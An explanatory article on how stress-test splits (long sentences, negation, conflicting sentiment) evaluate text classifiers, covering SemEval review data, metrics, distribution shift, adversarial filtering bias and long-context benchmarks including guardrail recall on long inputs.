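# Stress-test splits for text classifiers: long inputs, negation and conflicting sentiment

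## What a stress-test split measures

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Developers train a model on texts that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then score the model on test data, which are labelled texts not used in training. Usually they create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. The score is an average over the whole test set.

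An average score can hide complete failure on a rare kind of text. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 reviews, and 50 of them praise one thing and criticise another. A classifier that gets all 50 wrong and 930 of the other 950 right still scores 93%. A larger test set would not help, because mixed reviews would still make up 5% of it.

To make a stress-test split, researchers use a stated rule to select labelled texts that share a suspected difficulty, then score the classifier on those texts alone. For example, *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (Xia, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for long sentences, sentences with conflicting opinions and sentences with complex negation.

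Besides rarity, another reason to do this is that models with the same average score can work differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that developers can't use a randomly chosen test set to distinguish such models. One may rely on the structure its developers wanted, and the other on something that merely correlated with the labels in that dataset. Such differences appear even between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

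### One sentence, two opinions

No single sentiment label fits the sentence "Average to good Thai food, but terrible delivery." Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* that classifying whole sentences assumes one sentiment towards one topic. Reviewers can express several in the same sentence. In aspect-level sentiment classification, the program receives the sentence and one aspect, meaning one thing the opinion is about, and returns only the sentiment towards that aspect.

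*Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Xue and Li, 2018) illustrates the resulting data with the Thai food sentence, which appears once with the aspect "food" and the label "positive", and again with the aspect "delivery" and the label "negative". Each combination of a sentence, an aspect and its label is an aspect instance, so a sentence with four aspects yields four instances. An aspect may be a term in the text, such as "Thai food", or a category from a fixed list. Here, the category "service" covers the delivery, even though the word "service" isn't in the sentence.

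### The SemEval reviews

SemEval is a series of research competitions in language processing. Its restaurant and laptop reviews from 2014 to 2016 are the most widely used data for this task, according to Zhang and colleagues' survey. In *SemEval-2014 Task 4*, Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2014) released 3,841 English sentences about restaurants and 3,845 about laptops, and set aside 800 from each domain for testing. A graduate student labelled most of the sentences, and an expert linguist helped with doubtful cases. Some cases remained unclear. For example, "12.44 seconds boot time" could be praise, a complaint or a plain fact, and the annotators saw each sentence without the rest of its review.

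The 2014 annotators could label an aspect positive, negative, neutral or "conflict". The "conflict" label marks a single aspect that draws both praise and blame. SemEval's *Task Description* gives the example "The fajitas were great to taste, but not to see". One of the stress-test splits is based on a different property, conflicting polarity, which means that a text has at least one positive and one negative aspect. The Thai food sentence has conflicting polarity but no "conflict" label. Many later researchers dropped the "conflict" instances, and Xue and Li warn that results obtained this way are not comparable with those of the original competition.

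A year later the organisers switched to whole reviews. For restaurants, *SemEval-2015 Task 12* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2015) has 254 reviews for training and 96 for testing. Each aspect category became a pair of an entity and an attribute, such as food and quality. These finer categories made the "conflict" label nearly redundant, and the organisers removed it. On the 2015 task page, SemEval splits the fajitas example into two instances, positive for quality and negative for style. *SemEval-2016 Task 5* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2016) merged the 2015 training and test reviews into one training set and collected 90 restaurant and 80 laptop reviews in English as new test data.

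Sentences with several aspects are common in all four datasets. Xia and colleagues found more than one aspect in 52.5% of the 2014 restaurant test sentences that have at least one labelled aspect. The share is between 35% and 37% in the 2014 laptop data and the two later restaurant sets.

### A one-word classifier

A classifier might learn only that "terrible" means negative. It would then label every aspect in a sentence negative if the sentence contains "terrible", and positive otherwise. It would get "The delivery was terrible" right. In the Thai food sentence, it would get the delivery right and the food wrong. It would also fail on "The delivery was not terrible" and on "The soup arrived cold", a complaint that doesn't contain the word.

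"Terrible" is a surface cue, a word or other shallow feature that often occurs with a label and lets a classifier do well without working out the meaning. Surface cues also occur outside text. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink was an excellent predictor in the collected photographs, but it is absent in patients no doctor has examined yet.

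A classifier that always answers "positive" can get most of the way to a respectable score on an ordinary test without reading the text, because restaurant reviews lean positive. On the 2014 restaurant test data, it is correct for 64.19% of aspect terms, while the best competing system reached 80.95%. Xue and Li conclude that a classifier for overall sentiment might be good enough where a sentence carries only one sentiment, so they built a small separate test set from sentences whose aspects have different labels.

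### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test instances that a classifier labels correctly. All three SemEval competitions used it as the official score for sentiment. It weights every instance equally, so it mostly reflects how well the classifier does on common labels.

Other measures are calculated for one label at a time. Precision is the share of a classifier's "negative" outputs that are truly negative. Recall is the share of the truly negative instances that it labels "negative". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels. It is still in use. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which describes a competition entry for detecting polarised text, gives it as the task's official metric.

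The table shows these measures for the one-word classifier on 100 invented aspect instances. The word "terrible" appears in eight of the 20 negative instances and in two positive ones, where it describes something else in the sentence.

| Label | True instances | Times output | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 90 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Negative | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
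| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 76 out of 100, or 0.76. Macro-F1 is (0.85 + 0.53 + 0.00) / 3, or 0.46. The classifier never outputs "neutral", so its precision for that label is undefined and its F1 is counted as zero by convention. Missing every neutral example lowers accuracy by ten points, and the zero F1 lowers the maximum possible macro-F1 by a third.

However, macro-F1 is sensitive to individual predictions on a rare label. If the classifier had labelled one of the ten neutral instances correctly, accuracy would rise by one point and macro-F1 by about six. The rare label can be even rarer in real data: Xia and colleagues count 32 neutral instances out of 650 in the 2016 restaurant test data. Their own classifier scores 94.87% accuracy there and 84.38% macro-F1. Both figures are probably too high, since the data come without a separate development set and Xia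 and colleagues report the best test score from each training run. But the ten-point gap between the two measures is typical of these data, and macro-F1 will vary more on a stress-test split that keeps only some of the 32 neutral instances.

### When test data differ from training data

A stress-test split comes from a collection that may well include some of the classifier's training data. Other tests deliberately use data from elsewhere. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "distribution shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions. The meaning of a lower score depends heavily on the kind of difference.

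Write x for the text (with its aspect) and y for the label. The joint probability of a text and its label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes while its partner stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given text, p(y | x), does not. For example, a classifier might be trained on restaurant reviews and tested on hotel reviews, where a complaint about a rude receptionist is as negative as one about a rude waiter. The 2015 competition included this test, with 266 hotel sentences and no hotel training data.

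Under label shift, the proportions of the labels, p(y), change, while the distribution of texts within each label, p(x | y), stays the same. In the 2015 restaurant data, 72.43% of the training labels are positive, compared with only 53.72% of the test labels. Most teams scored slightly better on the laptop data than on the restaurant data that year. The organisers thought the surplus of positive training examples had probably biased the restaurant models, but they did not test this.

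When the meaning of the labels changes, the correct label for the same text changes, and so does p(y | x). Researchers call this concept shift. For example, "The fajitas are their first plate" is neutral under the 2014 rules because it states a fact. The 2015 rules give it no label and use "neutral" for lukewarm opinions. SemEval's *Task 5*, the task page for 2016, gives "Food was okay, nothing great" as a neutral example. A classifier that learned "neutral" correctly from 2014 data can therefore lose points when tested on 2015 data.

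Real comparisons mix these changes. In 2015 a model that one team had developed for restaurants scored 85.84% on the hotel test, about ten points above the same team's 75.50% on restaurants. This doesn't show that the model understood hotels better, because the hotel test was easier even without reading the text. Always answering "positive" was right for 71.68% of the hotel labels and 53.72% of the restaurant ones. The same caution applies to a stress-test split. Picking texts by length is meant to change only p(x), but long sentences may also contain more neutral or negative aspects, which would change the label proportions too.

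According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, the vast majority of studies examined covariate shift, and a growing share assumed without checking that their test data differed from the training data. The review suggests that the main reason is probably the use of huge training corpora, which are often unpublished and so cannot be compared with a test set.

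### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" for any evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs. They think of it as a check on a contract, in which developers state how the model should behave, specifically enough for a test to prove them wrong. "The label for the food must not depend on the delivery" would be such a contract. They distinguish three ways of testing a contract.

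A stratified evaluation divides an ordinary test set by the values of a chosen feature and compares the scores of the subgroups. Fairness research does this with groups of people, for instance by skin type in image recognition. A stress-test split is a stratified evaluation of texts. It can measure how much worse, if at all, a classifier does on long sentences than on short ones, using sentences that people really wrote. The scores alone don't show why, because long sentences also have more aspects and more chances of a stray negation. The one-word classifier, for example, would do badly on sentences with conflicting polarity, but a researcher who saw only the score could not tell whether the word "terrible" or something else caused the errors.

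Shifted evaluations score a model on data that differ from the training data in a specified way. Researchers may transform existing inputs, as when computer-vision researchers add noise to photographs, or collect new data by a different procedure. Both methods test whether the model's average score holds up under the new conditions, which matters to someone who wants to use a restaurant classifier on hotel reviews. However, a good result is weak evidence of understanding, because "terrible" is negative in hotel reviews too, and the one-word classifier could still score well.

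Contrastive evaluations compare paired inputs. The researcher changes a text in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes as it should. If "terrible delivery" in the Thai food sentence becomes "slow delivery", the delivery is still negative, but the one-word classifier switches from "negative" to "positive". If it becomes "quick delivery", the label for the food should stay the same, but the output for the food flips too. These two edits come much closer to exposing the cue than any average could. D'Amour and colleagues recommend paired inputs for this purpose because averages can obscure fine-grained patterns. The drawback is that somebody has to think of the right edits, since a classifier that relied on "awful" instead of "terrible" would pass both of these.

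## How the three splits are selected

Xia and colleagues built their splits to test one part of their own model rather than as a general benchmark. The model passes each sentence through DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that processes text in a stack of layers. A component called DepthGRU then combines the outputs of the last six layers, from shallowest to deepest. To test whether this order matters, they compared the full model with versions that removed DepthGRU or reversed or shuffled the layer order. They expected the order to matter most on sentences whose sentiment can't be determined from single words.

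The selection rules can be fairly rough for comparing two versions of a model, because both are tested on the same sentences. Anyone who wants to repeat the selection, or to rank unrelated classifiers on the resulting splits, needs details that Xia and colleagues leave out.

### From four datasets to three splits

They first merged the training sets of the 2014 laptop data and the 2014, 2015 and 2016 restaurant data into one pool, and the four test sets into another. Going by their counts for the official data, the training pool has 9,095 aspect instances and the test pool has 3,005. The 2015 test reviews are in both pools because SemEval reused them as training data in 2016. They then applied the same three rules to each pool.

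The rule for the long split uses length in subwords. Before DeBERTa processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into subwords, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "food" is normally one subword, while a rarer one like "bruschetta" may become three or four. Punctuation counts too. A sentence with many misspellings or rare words is therefore longer in subwords than its word count suggests, and another model's tokenizer would give slightly different lengths.

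In each of the two pools, Xia and colleagues kept every sentence at or above the 90th percentile of subword length, which is roughly the longest tenth. They report neither threshold. In the test pool, these sentences supply 508 instances, or 17% of the total, because long sentences mention more aspects. The paper's figures for aspects per sentence imply that the test pool has about 1,830 sentences. The long split would then have about 183 sentences with 2.8 aspects each, compared with an average of 1.6 across the whole pool.

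The conflict split contains sentences with conflicting polarity. It includes every aspect of such a sentence, so a neutral remark about the menu would add a third instance to the two from the Thai food sentence. This rule depends on human labels rather than wording, so it can't be used to find difficult sentences in unlabelled reviews, though the other two rules could.

A sentence enters the negation split if it is longer than 40 subwords and contains a negation cue, meaning a word or affix that signals negation. Xia and colleagues give "no", "not", "never", "n't" and "without" as examples but don't provide a complete list. The length condition seems to exclude most sentences with negation. In a separate analysis of 1,117 test instances, the researchers found negation in 209 (19%), but the negation split contains only 77 of the 3,005 pooled instances (under 3%). For example, "The delivery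 was not terrible", which the one-word classifier misclassifies, is far too short to qualify.

The negation split therefore overlaps with the long split. If the threshold for long test sentences is 41 subwords or lower, every test sentence in the negation split is also in the long split. A poor score on the negation split could then be due to either length or negation.

### How the filters change the labels

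Each filter changes the mix of labels as well as the difficulty. The table compares the three test splits with the four official test sets combined.

| Test data | Instances | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four test sets | 3,005 | 1,905 (63.4%) | 434 (14.4%) | 666 (22.2%) |
| Long | 508 | 274 (53.9%) | 78 (15.4%) | 156 (30.7%) |
| Conflict | 198 | 96 (48.5%) | 6 (3.0%) | 96 (48.5%) |
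| Negation | 77 | 29 (37.7%) | 8 (10.4%) | 40 (51.9%) |

A classifier that always answers "positive" drops from 63% on the pooled data to 38% on the negation split. Because it ignores the text, the drop reflects a different mix of labels rather than harder sentences. The conflict split has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative instances because the selection rule requires at least one of each in every sentence. It has almost no neutral instances.

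The change in label shares can also make a split easier. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of positive, 85% of negative and 60% of neutral instances, whatever the sentence looks like, would reach 87.7% accuracy on the pooled test data, 86.6% on the long split and 86.2% on the negation split. It would reach 89.1% on the conflict split, which has almost no neutral instances. This may partly explain why Xia and colleagues' model reaches about 95% accuracy on the conflict split. Comparing accuracy label by label, or reweighting each split to match the label shares of the whole pool, would remove this effect.

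Rankings can change too. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the relation between a comparison on the kept items and the same comparison on all of them. For any score that is an average over items, such as accuracy,

Δ(all) = (1 − W) × Δ(kept) + W × Δ(excluded)

where W is the excluded share and each Δ is the first model's average score minus the second's. The conflict split leaves out 93.4% of the pooled test instances. A classifier that leads by five points on it gains only 0.33 points overall from that lead, and it falls behind on the full pool if it is more than about 0.35 points worse on everything else. A ranking on the conflict split is thus close to useless as a guide to the overall ranking.

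The published scores also don't match the instance counts. Xia and colleagues average accuracy over three runs, so with 77 negation instances, the average must be a whole number of correct answers out of 231. Their 83.81% for that split is impossible, because 193 correct answers give 83.55% and 194 give 83.98%. It matches 176 out of 210, which means 70 instances. Similarly, their accuracies on the other two splits fit 481 long instances rather than 508, and 174 conflict instances rather than 198. They may have removed duplicates before scoring, but they don't mention it. The label shares behind the scores may therefore differ slightly from those in the table.

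### Choosing the training data

The term "stress-test split" covers several experiments that differ in their training data. In one of them, researchers train the classifier on the whole training pool and test it on the difficult subset. The training data then includes difficult texts at their natural rate. About 16% of the pooled training instances come from long sentences, 9% from sentences with conflicting polarity and 3% from sentences that meet the negation rule. The score measures how well an ordinary classifier handles a kind of text that it had some chance to learn, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

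Researchers can also remove the difficult texts from the training data and test only on such texts. This test is much harder because the classifier has to generalize to a kind of text it has never seen. Removing the 778 conflict instances leaves 8,317 training instances, none of them from a sentence with conflicting polarity. A classifier could fit these instances while ignoring which aspect it is asked about, except in sentences that mix neutral aspects with positive or negative ones. If it then failed on the conflict split, the gap in its training data would be enough to explain the failure, so the result would not show that the classifier is unable to learn to distinguish between aspects.

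In another design, researchers filter the training and test data by the same rule, so a classifier trained on long sentences is also tested on long sentences. This leaves little distribution shift between training and test. In the conflict data, 47.8% of the training instances and 48.5% of the test instances are positive. The label shares in the negation data also differ by at most four points. Only the long data differ noticeably, with 45% positive in training and 54% in the test. A classifier trained this way can learn patterns in the subset, for instance that a long sentence containing "not" is most likely negative.

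Filtering also leaves much less training data. The negation rule cuts 9,095 training instances to 314, so a bad score may only reflect a lack of examples. A good score would show that the classifier can specialise in sentences with negation, but not whether a classifier trained on ordinary reviews would handle them.

Xia and colleagues do not state which data they trained on for these experiments. They describe merging the official training sets "into a single training set", which suggests that they trained on everything. But they also list class counts for the filtered training data, and they would have had little reason to filter those data without training on them. This matters less for their own comparison, provided that the versions with and without DepthGRU had the same training data. It matters a great deal if the scores are taken as evidence of robustness, because filtering both the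 training and test data would remove most of the difference between them that the model is supposed to withstand.

### Selecting what models get wrong

Xia and colleagues selected the splits by what Li calls fixed rules, which don't depend on any model's answers. They measured sentence length with DeBERTa's tokenizer, but whether DeBERTa would label a sentence correctly had no effect on its selection. The alternative is to run some classifiers first and keep the texts they mislabel.

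In *Sentiment Analysis Is Not Solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) used six English datasets with one sentiment label per sentence, drawn from news, tweets, other short posts, and reviews of hotels, films and products. On each dataset they trained four classifiers, from a simple model that ignores word order to BERT, a pretrained language model. All four classifiers mislabelled the same 1,113 of the 7,162 test sentences. The researchers read these sentences and judged that 277 had the wrong label in the original data, so a quarter of the apparent failures may have been correct answers. They removed those sentences, which left 836.

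They also annotated the failures for 18 phenomena, several of which could apply to one sentence. The most frequent were sentences without any sentiment (214), mixed opinions (185), unusual spelling or hashtags (180), "desirable elements" such as "It had a pool" (144), and idioms (132). Negation accounted for 97. Selecting by failure has an advantage over writing rules in advance, because a researcher writing rules would surely have thought of negation and mixed opinions but probably not of desirable elements.

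The counts alone don't show how hard each phenomenon is, because they leave out the sentences that the classifiers got right. For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences. The distance between the negation cue and the sentiment word was almost the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.7 words respectively. But the cue did not apply to the words that carried the sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the incorrectly classified ones. A rule that only checks for a cue, like the one for the 2026 negation split, may therefore admit many sentences that a classifier can get right without accounting for the negation.

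Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) selected the test sentences in *DynaSent* so that their best classifiers would score at chance. They first trained a classifier, Model 0, on existing sentiment data and used it to search Yelp reviews. For half of the sentences they sampled, Model 0's prediction disagreed with the star rating, such as a sentence from a one-star review that it labelled positive. Five crowdworkers then judged each sentence, since a harsh review can contain a kind remark. From the results, the researchers assembled a test set of 3,600 sentences, split equally between positive, negative and neutral, on which Model 0 had a macro-F1 of 33.3%.

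For the second round, the researchers added the new training sentences from the first round to the training data and trained Model 1. Crowdworkers then edited review sentences to try to make Model 1 fail, and the researchers assembled another 720 test sentences on which Model 1 also scored at chance. The table gives the macro-F1 of both models in percent.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
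|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 33.3 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 76.6 |
| Model 1 | 81.4 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 |

Each model does far worse than the other on the test set built against it. Model 1's lead on the first test partly reflects real learning, because it had trained on similar sentences. But it trails Model 0 by more than 23 points on the second test, while the gap is never more than seven points on the three outside test sets. Someone who saw only the second test would conclude that Model 0 was a much better classifier. People can classify the sentences in both tests well, since Potts and colleagues put human performance at 88% and 90%, which they call a conservative estimate.

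The bias arises because every classifier makes some errors that others don't share. Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly and their errors are independent. On a test set made of the 100 sentences that one of them missed, that classifier scores 0% and the other about 90%, although they are equally good. The four classifiers in Barnes and colleagues' study all score zero on the final 836 sentences because those sentences were chosen for being ones that all four got wrong. If a fifth classifier got 30% of them right, that would not be evidence that it is better than the four.

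Using a panel of models does not remove the problem. Li considers a rule that keeps an item if fewer than half of four models solve it. A model's own vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item, in which case the item is kept only if the model fails it. Every item that its vote keeps in the test set is therefore one it failed. Li shows that, if the same answers are used for voting and scoring, a panel model can score no higher than it would if an outside model had voted in its place. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty also applied to answers the same models gave in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, others from that line were at a slight disadvantage even though they had not voted.

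Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a stronger effect among related models. They removed the easy items from four test sets, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn to identify them. Two of the test sets were for natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. On one of these, most classifiers scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing gives about 33%. A classifier did much worse if it had started from the same pretrained model as the filter, even though the researchers had trained the two separately.

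The ranking of the other classifiers also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that this could be partly noise, because a difference of a few items decides the ranking when all scores are near chance. They also found that filtering tended to select items on which human annotators had disagreed, which fits with the 277 wrong labels that Barnes and colleagues had to remove.

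Fixed rules avoid these biases, but they include many sentences that turn out to be easy. Researchers also have to set the rules before they look at the scores. If they tried several length limits and kept the one at which a new component helped most, the selection would again depend on model outputs. Xia and colleagues give no sign of having done this, but they do not explain why they set the limit in the negation rule at 40 subwords.

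## Splitting by length

Long sentences tend to have more clauses and more words unrelated to the aspect in question, as well as more aspects and negations. For the one-word classifier, each extra clause is another place where "terrible" could describe something other than that aspect.

Length can also help a classifier, because a longer text may contain more clues to the label. The review "Nice pasta" contains only one. If the reviewer adds that the sauce was delicious and that she ordered a second plate, a classifier can miss one clue and still get the label right. Whether long texts are harder than short ones can therefore depend on the task.

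Many classifiers read only the beginning of a very long text. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, takes at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Longformer, a model built for long documents, takes 4,096. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model to sort laws, speeches and news reports in five languages by policy topic. On long documents, limiting the Longformer to the first 512 tokens made no significant difference, and the larger of two XLM-RoBERTa models outperformed it. The opening of a law probably reveals its topic. Truncation would do more harm to the classification of a restaurant review that gives its verdict in the last line.

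Sebők and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size made up of short texts, long texts, or an even mix of the two. The mixed set gave the best results on long documents, so a classifier meant only for long texts can benefit from short ones in training.

Accuracy can clearly fall with length while the cause remains unknown. Kościałkowski and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Divide (Text) and Conquer (Sentiment)*, suspected that long passages are hard to classify because they mix sentiments. They confirmed that accuracy on sentiment data drops beyond a certain length, then classified the parts of each passage separately and averaged the results. This rarely beat classifying the whole passage at once. With one of their classifiers, accuracy went from 82% to 81% on Amazon reviews and from 56% to 52% on tweets. They concede that they did not investigate why accuracy drops with length and that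 conflicting sentiment may not be the cause.

### Holding out the longest tenth

Researchers also use length splits to estimate how a model will do on data that nobody has collected yet. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested this on seven tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. Two are ordinary text classification: sorting news headlines into five genres and predicting the emoji in a tweet. Two test whether a simple classifier can use BERT's representation of a sentence to detect whether two neighbouring words were swapped, or to identify which word from a list the sentence contains. The other three are tagging parts of speech, writing headlines and estimating the quality of machine translations.

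The length split put sentences above a length threshold, roughly the longest tenth, in the test set and left the rest for training. Every test sentence was therefore longer than any training sentence.

They compared the result with a random split and with a split that made the training and test data as different as they could. They measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move one set of points to turn it into another. Finding the split with the greatest distance is computationally infeasible, so they picked a random text and put its nearest neighbours in the test set.

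Finally, they scored the models on new samples from similar sources. The tweets came from the day after the training period, and the news headlines came from the last year of the collection. For the two BERT tasks, they trained on one collection of books and took new sentences from another.

Because guessing is easier on some test sets than on others, Søgaard and colleagues report error reduction instead of raw scores:

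r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's performance and p_b is the baseline's. In most of the tasks, the baseline guesses at random. A value of 1 means the system makes no errors, 0 means it performs as well as the baseline, and a negative value means it performs worse. If guessing gets half the answers right, the 0.808 for swapped words on the random split corresponds to 90.4% accuracy, and the 0.450 on new data corresponds to 72.5%.

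| Task | Random | Longest tenth | Greatest distance | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News genre | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Emoji | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word in sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |

For headline writing, the baseline copies the input sentence. The table omits translation quality, for which they report the error itself: 0.626 on the random split, 0.621 on the longest tenth, 0.711 at the greatest distance and 0.767 on new data.

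The longest texts were easier than random ones in both text classification tasks, even though the models had never trained on texts of that length. Longer headlines probably contain more names of people and places that indicate their genre. In the two BERT tasks, the longest sentences were much harder, presumably because a single swap is harder to detect among forty words than among ten and the extra words don't help reveal it.

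For these two tasks, Søgaard and colleagues also drew sentence lengths at random and held out all sentences of those lengths. The scores stayed close to those on the original split. For swapped words, the score was 0.798, compared with 0.800 on the original split. Leaving some lengths out of training therefore does little harm when the training data include both shorter and longer sentences. The problem is with long sentences, though this experiment can't separate their difficulty from the lack of training on them.

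### Predicting error on new data

Random splits overestimated performance on new data in all seven tasks. The length split did so in five, and the split with the greatest distance in four. Søgaard and colleagues report that the mean squared difference from results on new data was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the split with the greatest distance. They recommend testing on several independently collected samples or, if that is impossible, on several biased splits.

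The average overstates how well the length split predicts results for text classification. The two BERT tasks account for almost 90% of the random split's total squared difference. For the other five tasks, the average squared difference is about 0.005 for random splits and 0.009 for the length split. For emoji and news, the random-split result is closer to the result on new texts, because the longest texts were easier than random ones while the new texts were harder.

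There is little reason to expect length to be a good proxy for whatever makes new data harder. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained headline generators on articles from either 1994–1998 or 1999–2003 and tested both on 2004. The model trained on the older articles had only about half the newer model's advantage over copying the input sentence. One cause was that "US" had become more common and "U.S." less so, which holding out long sentences would not have revealed.

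Random splits can also rank models in the wrong order. Removing the final layer of the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new data from 0.927 to 0.930. However, this was one comparison on one task, and most of the study used a single model per task.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, compared four models and made the opposite recommendation. Their task was morphological segmentation, or cutting a word into its meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, they set aside part of the data as a new test sample, then divided the rest into training and evaluation data, either at random or by maximising the Wasserstein distance between the two.

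When the new sample was drawn at random, random splits predicted the results almost perfectly. The best model had an F1 of 0.80 on both the evaluation data and the new sample. With the distance-based split, it scored 0.76 in evaluation and 0.79 on the new sample. Random splits were almost certain to predict well here, because a random evaluation set and a random new sample from the same word list differ only by chance.

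Liu and Dorr also chose new samples that were as distant as possible from the remaining data. For these samples, random splits overestimated F1 by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.09 for distance-based splits. Distance-based splits therefore predicted the score better when the new data were different, as Søgaard and colleagues would expect. Random splits were slightly better for ranking the models, matching the order on the distant sample in 78.67% of cases, compared with 75.79% for distance-based splits. Models trained on random splits also scored higher on the new samples.

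Liu and Dorr's study provides no direct evidence about length. They tried splitting their data by the number and length of a word's parts but dropped this method because most of their datasets had no suitable threshold. They don't extend their conclusion to other tasks, but they suggest testing length splits on text classification.

*Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (Liu and Prud'hommeaux, 2022), an earlier study of the same task, helps explain the disagreement. It found that a model's performance on other samples depended mainly on how many word parts the training and test data shared and on whether their words had similar numbers of parts. A biased split is likely to predict new results well if its test data differ from the training data in the same way as the new data do. A length split is therefore a sensible way to forecast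 performance for a developer who has trained on single sentences and will classify whole reviews. It has no clear advantage over a random split for a developer who expects next year's reviews to be about as long as this year's.

### Inputs of thousands of words

Large language models can read inputs hundreds of times longer than a SemEval sentence, and researchers again began by comparing scores at different lengths. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (Xu, Ye and Ren, 2024) described Task Haystack, an early test built around classification. The test gave each model a few labelled examples of a task and measured its accuracy on new items. It then measured accuracy again with the same examples in a longer prompt that also contained instructions and examples for other tasks. A model passed if its accuracy was not significantly lower with the longer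 prompt.

In the main experiment, with 16 tasks, Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed 91.2% of the tests when prompts were about 4,000 tokens long and 47.5% when they were 32,000. But a failed test could reflect a modest loss of accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's average accuracy was 74.2% with the other tasks in the prompt and 80.3% without them. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, passed 88.8% of the tests at that length, and its average accuracy was slightly higher with the other tasks than without them.

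Many tests of how input length affects accuracy still use different examples at each length. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs, was right on 93.5% of examples with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% of those with around 20,000. The questions in the longer examples may also have been harder.

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the short and long items differ in much more than length. They come from two different reading tests: the short items are from SQuAD and average 1,000 tokens, while the long ones are from NarrativeQA and average 95,000. The paper argues that leaving texts at their natural length gives stronger causal evidence than padding or cutting them, but a lower score on the long items could just as well mean that NarrativeQA is harder.

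Experiments on content moderation come closer to isolating the effect of the surrounding text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrails, which are models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They placed short labelled texts among neutral Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives the recall of unsafe texts, in percent, for four of the models.

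| Model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73 | 81.27 | 68.91 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86 | 86.95 | 50.32 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.14 | 25.86 | 14.50 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36 | 13.73 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the 13 models, recall of unsafe texts fell from 76.04% to 25.10%. Recall of safe texts barely changed on average, so most of the additional errors were missed unsafe texts. An ordinary test on short texts would not have revealed this problem, because WildGuard did better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on short texts but missed almost all the unsafe long ones.

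The researchers then filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text, and recall fell only from 85.41% to 67.50%. They conclude that dilution, the shrinking share of unsafe words, does more harm than length. But the 18-point drop does not isolate the effect of length, because repeating the evidence might help a model, and text with thousands of repetitions is unlike anything people normally write.

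Two further results support the dilution explanation. For six of the guardrails, the researchers hid everything except the unsafe text from the model, and average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the unsafe text remains. They also divided inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words and labeled the whole input unsafe if any chunk was classified as unsafe. Together with a rule for choosing the chunk size, this raised the average F1 for unsafe texts from 64.86% to 82.03%. Labeling the whole input by a single chunk suits moderation, where one unsafe passage decides the label. It would not work for the overall sentiment of a review, because a review with one complaint can still be positive.

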